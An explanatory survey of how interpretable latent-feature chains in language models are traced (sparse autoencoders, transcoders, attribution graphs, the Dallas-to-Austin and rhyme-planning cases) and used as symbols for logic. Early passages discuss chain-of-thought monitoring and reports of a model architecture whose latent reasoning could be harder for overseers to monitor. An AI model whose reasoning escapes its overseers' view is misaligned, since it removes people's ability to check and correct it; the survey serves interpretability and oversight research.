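# Chains of Interpretable Latent Features as Reasoning in Language and Vision Models

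## What a chain of latent features would be

A chain of latent features is a sequence of intermediate patterns of activity inside a neural network, where a person can label each pattern and each one helps cause the next. A language model asked for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands might go from an internal pattern for the mountain to one for Japan, and then to one for the yen, without writing the word "Japan". Researchers disagree about whether models work this way and whether engineers should build models that do.

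Most people who want to follow a model's reasoning currently read what it writes. Frontier models write their ideas in English in what *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) calls a "scratchpad", and AI companies use that text for oversight. The text may become less useful. OpenAI reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some architecture changes improve the reasoning a model can do without writing anything, and it expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. This makes it somewhat more urgent to work out what researchers could read instead.

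### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer as two additions:

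x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 10 unless something in between has cancelled it, so one step in a chain can directly affect a much later one. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. Vision transformers work in much the same way, with image patches in place of words.

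### Why neurons make poor steps

Neurons, the individual units of an MLP, mostly make poor steps for a chain in language models, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with the directions pointing to the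 corners of a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, since activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. Large vectors also have room for many features, since *n* dimensions hold only *n* directions at exact right angles but a number exponential in *n* of directions that are nearly so. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features even though the directions don't overlap.

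An activation of two numbers is enough to show how overlapping storage works and where it breaks down. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane at 120° to one another. With made-up labels, they could be:

- French text: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. French text at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into the correct reading of 2, 0 and 0. Adding a dog at strength 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products to 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the reading has too little French and no dog. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish that input from one with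 no active features.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large collection of activations. It is a network with one very wide hidden layer, and it learns to rebuild each activation *x* from a small number of active features:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here *z* is the list of feature strengths, usually much longer than *x* and mostly zeros. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, the rows of *E* detect the features, and *b* and *c* are constant offsets. Training minimises

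‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the summed strengths, with α setting how much the penalty counts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied a version of this to small open models, using the same directions for detecting and rebuilding. Some later designs fix the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

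Without the penalty, the answer would be arbitrary. In the example above, the strengths (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) rebuild (1.5, 0.87) equally well, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The penalty is 3α for the first and 6α for the second, so it favours (2, 1, 0), the true answer. But a strong penalty can favour a wrong answer. The strengths (1.5, 0, 0), which leave out the dog, have a squared error of 0.75 and a penalty of only 1.5α, so their loss is lower than that of the true strengths when α is above 0.5.

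SAE features are therefore estimates, and researchers partly choose how many there are. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and caution against treating such figures as a count of the model's own concepts. For the same reason, they prefer to call an SAE's units "latents", though much of the literature says "features".

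A feature's label is also an estimate. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For the first five features in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Even a label that sounds plausible can score low, as "Legal terms and court case references" did at 0.19.

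### From features to paths

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model. It gives no simple account of how features in one layer produce features in a later one, because the MLPs in between mix thousands of neurons. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target: it receives the input of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output. Its loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

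where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ plays the part of α. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an understandable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 from an SAE.

The gain is that influence between features becomes a multiplication. The direct contribution of feature *i* to a later feature *j* at the same position is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

the strength of the earlier feature times the dot product of the direction it writes with the direction the later one detects. The strength changes from input to input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. Suppose "Mount Fuji" has strength 2 and its dot product with "Japan" is 0.6. It contributes 1.2. If the offset of "Japan" is −1 and nothing else feeds it, "Japan" comes on at 0.2. Had "Mount Fuji" been at 1.5, the contribution would have been 0.9 and "Japan" would have stayed off.

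Tracing back from a feature to its largest contributors, and then to theirs, gives a feature path, an ordered sequence in which each feature helps activate the next. An attribution graph collects the active features and their contributions for a single prompt. These contributions are calculated from the transcoders, so they describe the model only as far as the transcoders approximate its MLPs. The calculation also treats the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one word to another. A replacement model is a copy of a model with transcoder features in place of some of its components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the copy may use different mechanisms from the original, even when corrections make its outputs match exactly on a prompt.

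### Written steps and latent steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to put its steps in words. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, intermediate steps and an answer, and large models then wrote steps of their own. One test question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but after worked examples it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight worked examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Models did about as well as with no steps when they wrote a row of dots in place of the steps or gave the steps after the answer, so neither extra tokens alone nor recalled knowledge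 alone explains the gain. The paper left open how fully the text describes the computation behind the answer. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, and a chain of thought can be correct and fluent without being faithful.

A latent reasoning model takes intermediate steps without words. Ordinarily the model picks a token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Here the vector from the final layer becomes the next input itself. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, define the loop in two lines, which simplify to:

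hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

*F* is the transformer, and hₜ is its final-layer vector at the last position. Each hₜ is called a latent thought. The function *g* either leaves hₜ unchanged or applies a learned transformation to it. After a set number of rounds, the model goes back to producing text. Coconut and CODI, the two models that Aswal and colleagues study, both have this loop but learn to use it in different ways.

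Latent thoughts are attractive, according to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), because choosing a word discards whatever else the vector represented, such as several plausible next steps. Ordinary models don't lose all of this information, since later positions can still attend to what earlier layers computed at that position. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a latent thought in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is dense and unlabeled, so it is not itself a feature, and whether an SAE can break it into meaningful features has to be tested.

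This has moved beyond small research models. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites a September 2026 report in *The Information* that OpenAI had given its Astra model a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The reported technique, "recurrent depth", generally means running the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*).

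### Which way a chain runs, and where it comes from

People use "chain" for two kinds of sequence, which run in different directions. A chain can run up through the layers within one forward pass, with "Mount Fuji" active early, "Japan" in the middle and "yen" near the top. Attention may carry the chain from one word to another, but the chain can only go upwards, so the model's depth limits its length. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so such a chain can pass through at most 12 MLPs.

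A chain can also run along the sequence, where the result of one pass becomes an input to the next, either as a written token or as a latent thought. This kind of chain has no fixed limit on its length. With six latent thoughts, GPT-2 small makes seven passes, or 84 layers in sequence. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Coconut, gives this added depth as part of its motivation. The two kinds of chain combine, because a path through the layers produces each latent thought. Decoding "Japan" from a latent thought does not by itself identify the features along that path.

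A chain's origin matters as much as its direction, because it changes what a researcher has to show. Some chains are found in a trained model. A researcher fits transcoders to the model and traces a path, which is a hypothesis about a computation the model already performs. Other chains are imposed from outside by a program that reads off the active features, treats them as symbols and applies rules to them ("if Japan, then yen"). The program fixes the order of the steps, but the model's own answer may not depend on them. Finally, developers can train a model to form a chain by making it pass its intermediate results through a few sparse features. The steps then exist by design, though the model may still learn to reach its answers another way.

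### Four claims and three tests

Statements about feature chains vary a great deal in strength, and papers do not always make clear which one their evidence supports. It helps to keep four apart:

1. Readable: someone can decode the feature from the activations. "Japan" is active on the Mount Fuji question.
2. Predictive: the feature's activity forecasts the answer. When "Japan" is active the model tends to say "yen", and when it is not the model tends to get the question wrong.
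3. Causal: removing the feature changes the answer.
4. Ordered: the features act on one another in the order that the chain states. "Mount Fuji" turns on "Japan", and "Japan" turns on "yen".

Shi and colleagues note that many properties of an input are readable even in networks with random weights. They also describe experiments on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both models have a neuron that detects French, but the larger one hardly depends on it.

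Causal features do not have to form a chain, either. Suppose "Mount Fuji" and "Japan" each raise the score of "yen" directly and neither affects the other. Removing either one could change the answer, but a chain from "Mount Fuji" to "Japan" to "yen" would still be false. The claims are also not strictly nested, because a feature that is equally active on every input predicts nothing, yet the model may fail without it. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels. At the highest level, an account must correctly predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it.

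The causal and ordered claims need experiments that change the model's activations in mid-run. There are three standard ones.

Ablation removes a feature. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts the feature's strength times its direction, x − zᵢdᵢ, and lets the run continue. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to a feature active on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the score of a following "s", as expected. If the strength is misread, the subtraction is wrong too. In the plane with three features, French text and a dog together gave (1.5, 0.87), with French misread as 1.5. Subtracting that leaves (0, 0.87), which is not the dog's direction. An unchanged answer after ablation does not show that the removed part was unused, because a model can contain several circuits for the same behaviour, as Aswal and colleagues warn.

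Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, giving x + sdᵢ, where the researcher chooses *s*. If strengthening "Japan" on an unrelated prompt about money makes "yen" more likely, the direction can influence the output. It is less certain that the model ordinarily uses the direction this way, especially when *s* is far above any strength that occurs naturally.

Activation patching copies values from one run into another, which avoids invented strengths. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be "Bob". They ran the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in Bob's place, saved the feature strengths z̄, and put a chosen set *S* of them into the original run:

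x + Σ (z̄ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ, summed over the features i in S

They then measured how close the predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. A small number of SAE features moved the output further than the same number of directions from principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. Aswal and colleagues compute a recovery score for patching. They run a clean prompt and a different, "corrupted" one, insert an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and calculate 1 − (distance from clean after patching ÷ distance from clean before). A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means the patch increased the distance.

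To test the order of the features, a researcher has to combine these interventions. Ablating "Mount Fuji" should weaken both "Japan" and "yen". The researcher then restores "Japan" to its original strength while keeping "Mount Fuji" ablated. If "yen" recovers, the influence ran through "Japan". If it doesn't, "Mount Fuji" affects "yen" by some other route, and the proposed path is wrong or at least incomplete.

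Researchers hold four main views on feature chains. The first is that trained models already reason through chains of features, which the right tools can uncover. The second is that features can serve as symbols for explicit logic, whether or not the model reasons that way on its own. The third is that developers should train models to reason in sparse, readable steps instead of searching for such steps afterwards. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that many supposed reasoning features mostly track wording and activate because a text sounds like reasoning.

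## The view that models already reason through chains of features

The strongest case that trained models already reason through chains of features comes from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues introduced a method for tracing such chains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the model routinely takes several intermediate steps "in its head", within the forward pass. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that features are the basic units of computation inside a model, roughly as cells are the building blocks of an organism.

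Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model, and several generations of stronger models have followed. Many later studies still use it as their starting example, so this section covers it in detail.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, whereas an ordinary transcoder writes to only one. For layer ℓ, the equations are:

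a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of the layer's features, and E(ℓ) is the matrix that detects them. D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features in layer *k* write into layer ℓ. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero and leaves higher values unchanged. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

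where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, dᵢ is everything that feature *i* writes, and λ and *c* are constants. The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Because tanh levels off, the penalty mostly discourages features from being on at all, and adds little for a feature that is already strongly on. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

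The main gain from cross-layer transcoders is shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 in length, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features with ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer.

Shorter paths may also be less accurate. In the same example, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and they then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this loop, which the original model may well contain. The number of steps in a chain therefore depends partly on the tool used to find it.

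### Edges, sums and pruning

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate copy of the model for each prompt they trace. They replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder and fix the attention patterns, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at each layer and position to restore whatever the transcoder missed. Without these corrections, the best transcoder for a small research model led to the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

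The freezing makes the arithmetic simple. Attention normally depends on the activations in a complicated way, but once its pattern is fixed, moving a vector from one word to another is just multiplication by a fixed matrix. The only nonlinear step left between features is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* then has the same form as with an ordinary transcoder:

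A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a "virtual weight", so called because no single parameter in the model holds it. It adds up every linear route from the directions that *s* writes to the direction that *t* detects, whether the route stays at one word or passes through attention. Since all these routes are linear, their effects add, and the target's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

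h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

The sources are earlier features, the prompt's token embeddings, and the error terms. The most likely next tokens are at the top of the graph.

The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave part of the model's computation unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it correctly answered "(B)", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that part worked by changing where the model attended.

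Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the total arriving at the same target. This gives a matrix *M* of shares, from which they compute

B = M + M² + M³ + …

*M* covers direct links, M² covers paths with two links, and so on, so *B* measures how much one node influences another through all paths. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

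### A graph with three features

A small graph with made-up numbers shows how this works. "Dallas" is active at strength 2, and the other two features each have a threshold of 1:

- "Texas" receives 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from an error term. The sum is 1.8, so it comes on at 1.8.
- "Say Austin" receives 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 from "Texas" and 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 directly from "Dallas". The sum is 1.2, so it comes on at 1.2.

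"Texas" supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 83% of the input to "Texas", so the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for 62.5% of the input to "say Austin". The direct link from "Dallas" accounts for 25%, and the remaining 12.5% traces back to the unlabeled error term.

These shares don't determine what would happen if a path were missing. Deleting the direct link lowers the sum for "say Austin" to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the feature turns off even though the link supplied only a quarter of its input. Deleting "Texas" also turns it off. But if the threshold of "say Austin" were 0.25, either path alone would be enough, even though the edges would be the same.

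### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of features, and what a person would call one concept is usually spread over several of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The researchers therefore group related features into "supernodes" and draw arrows between the supernodes.

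In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues group features by hand, and their choices depend on the prompt. For a question about the capital of Texas, they formed a "capital" group from four features that respond most strongly to the exact word and others that respond to the idea in several languages. They put another feature, which responds to landmarks in central Texas, in the "say Austin" group because its most relevant effect on this prompt is to raise the score of "Austin". For a question about tourism, they might have grouped the same feature differently.

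This leaves room for error and for wishful labelling. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many features by looking at example texts alone when they studied addition problems, where they could check a feature's activity on every possible input. One important safeguard is that Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust a label to suit a result.

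### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

The graph contains a two-step path. The "Dallas" features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the "Texas" group. The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of capital cities in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the score of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin".

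Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model still named state capitals, mostly Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals.

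To replace the middle step, they then ran the model on the same question about Oakland, recorded which "California" features were active, and put those features into the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". The table gives the results that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for this swap and four others.

| Features inserted in place of "Texas" | Multiplier | Top answer | Probability |
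|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are the most persuasive evidence. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not explain why the model answers "Sacramento" when California is swapped in. Some later part of the model must take whichever place is represented at the middle step and look up its capital. The evidence is weaker for the last three rows, where the researchers had to insert the features at eight times their strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates.

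### The direct path from Dallas to Austin

The same graph has an edge that runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call it a shortcut and conclude that it coexists with genuine two-step reasoning. So the path through Texas is only one of the routes by which the model reached its answer.

It is hard to say how much the shortcut matters. In the California swap, the answer changed even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt and could still feed the shortcut, so the shortcut cannot have been strong enough to keep the answer as "Austin". But the swap pushed "Texas" well below zero and "California" to twice its usual strength, and the relative influence of the two paths could be different at normal strengths. Inhibiting "Dallas" doesn't settle the question either, because it cuts off both paths at once. As in the three-feature graph, the model might need both paths,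 or either one might be enough. A better test would block only the direct contribution and leave everything else at its normal strength.

This matters when using feature chains for oversight, because how much each path contributes could vary with the question. A shortcut seems more likely for a famous pair of cities than for an obscure town, since the training data will mention that pair together more often.

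The Dallas prompt isn't typical either. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs and the selection as biased. Another example is a medical question in which features for candidate diagnoses influence which symptom the model's next question is about. Together, the cases establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes works through intermediate steps, but they are weak evidence that it does so routinely.

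### Planning a rhyme

The Dallas path takes place before the model outputs a word, while the path in the rhyming case spans a whole line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

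Changing the features at the line break changed the ending. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results for the last word after "His hunger was like a starving":

- With no change, the model chose "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%.
- With "rabbit" suppressed, "habit" rose to 95%.
- With the rhyme sound suppressed, the top choices were "jaguar" and "cobra", which don't rhyme.
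- With an "ee" sound inserted instead, the top choice was "chimpanzee".

Steering at other positions had no effect. The planned word also affected the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" before the model had written "like a starving", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

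They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They leave open whether the transcoder lacked features for the missing words or the model doesn't always plan.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also uses a causal test. It counts a position as an active planning site only if replacing the activation there redirects the output towards another rhyme.

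The simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter version got over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote the right article. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their strength corrected many of the smaller models' errors.

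Hanna and Ameisen then tested the order of the steps by repeating the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that "accountant" could affect the article only directly. The effects became much weaker, which means much of the influence normally passes through intermediate features. This is better evidence for a chain than most studies offer, although the chain is only a few links long and covers a single word.

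The results for couplets were different. Qwen-3 had features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line but wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line, and the model retrieved the sound from there. Steering the sound changed the rhyme, with about 40% accuracy in the larger models, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the old words had. The model therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 apparently write rhyming couplets in different ways.

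Other models differ as well. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line, where planning would be useful, but not after the second. A similar feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and steering at that position doesn't change the model's rhyme. A path found in one model therefore may not exist in another that produces the same text.

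### The capitals path in other models

The path from city to state to capital has held up better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found it in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They traced the Dallas question through the model's own neurons, kept 257 with a large effect on the output, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

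This makes it unlikely that the chain is an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder. It also weakens the usual argument against neurons. Arora and colleagues report that neurons give circuits as small as those made from SAE features if researchers measure them inside the MLP, before it mixes them into its output, and use a better attribution method. The match with the six groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups to expect.

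Hand-picking is also slow. A researcher can take one to two hours to annotate one graph fully, so several groups have tried to automate the work. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a set of related test prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote, and have language models write the labels. On the capitals task, the automatic labels predicted the effect on the output better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. The two kinds of label were about equal at predicting which input words mattered. A person still chose the number of groups.

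The simplest approach has also been tested most widely. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into groups. They studied Google's small Gemma-2-2B model on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini missed them. Suppressing the intermediate group made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, including on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong.

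This is the best evidence that the Dallas case was not a lucky find, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-5 mini was given the question when it sorted the features, so it could have created a group for the state because the question implied one. The sorting also ignored the edges between features, so the 97 cases show that the middle step is present and matters, but not that the features act in the stated order.

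Patel and colleagues also tried ordinary text but found much less. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model choose the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the model had mentioned any water. The model then continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning, but the researchers didn't test it by intervention.

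### Longer reasoning

All of these paths end in one word or one line, but a model that reasons at length produces thousands of tokens, each with its own active features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deals with this by building a separate graph for each step the model writes. Anthropic still builds attribution graphs, but its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls studying transcripts through SAE features "unwieldy", since even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations.

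One remedy researchers are trying is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train an SAE on the averages. When a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged feature is more useful for spotting a problem, but averaging discards the order in which features were active, so it cannot recover the chain that led to the mistake.

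## The view that features can serve as symbols for explicit logic

Some researchers have a separate program apply logical rules to a model's features, instead of looking for chains the model already contains. Each feature, or small group of features, stands for a statement such as "the text mentions a bridge".

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a detailed example. Its method works on models that are already trained, whereas most earlier attempts to combine neural networks with symbols built the symbols in during training.

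### Neural-symbolic systems and concept bottlenecks

In a typical neural-symbolic system, a neural network turns raw input into concepts and a logical program draws conclusions from them. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network detects which of the two concepts are present in the camera image, and the rule then determines whether the car should stop.

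The hard part is symbol grounding, which means getting the symbol "red light" to respond only to red lights. If developers train the car only on whether it should stop, the network can learn to activate "red light" for pedestrians too. The car will still stop whenever it should, so correct answers don't prove that the symbols mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, and it becomes dangerous when the rules change. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it could drive into a pedestrian it has classed as a red light.

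Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, reduce this risk by training on the concepts directly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the design as

x → c → y

where *x* is the input, *c* is a list of scores for concepts that people have chosen, and *y* is the prediction. One loss compares *c* with human labels for the concepts, and another compares *y* with the right answer. The prediction depends on the input only through *c*, so anything the list leaves out is lost. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this often costs accuracy.

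Later designs add an unlabeled channel for whatever the named concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues used this approach in Steerling-8B, a language model with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its concept module sits just before the output layer and adds its parts together, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But it has only one stage of concepts, so its labeled contributions don't form a chain. *ActivationReasoning* uses a set of rules to derive one concept from another.

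### Turning features into true-or-false statements

Helff and colleagues define a concept as a name, a representation and a threshold. The name is a label such as "Bridge". The representation turns the SAE feature strengths at a token into one score, and the threshold τ is the level the score must pass for the concept to count as active. There are three kinds of representation:

- Single-feature: the score is the strength of one SAE feature.
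- Multi-feature: the score is a weighted average of several features' strengths, which helps when the SAE has split a concept into pieces.
- Decision tree: the score is a probability, which comes from a short series of tests on feature strengths. A tree for "hate" could require features for slurs and for demeaning stereotypes, and exclude educational uses of the same words.

A user can choose the features by hand, but Helff and colleagues mostly find them automatically from labelled text. They compare each feature's average strength on tokens that belong to the concept with its average on all other tokens. The feature with the largest difference becomes the single-feature representation, and the top few form the multi-feature one. The researchers fit the decision tree to the same labels.

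They then pick the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of the concept's tokens at or above τ + share of other tokens below τ)

A threshold that catches 90% of the "Bridge" tokens and excludes 98% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 94%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because hardly any tokens are about bridges, so a detector that never fired would score close to 100%.

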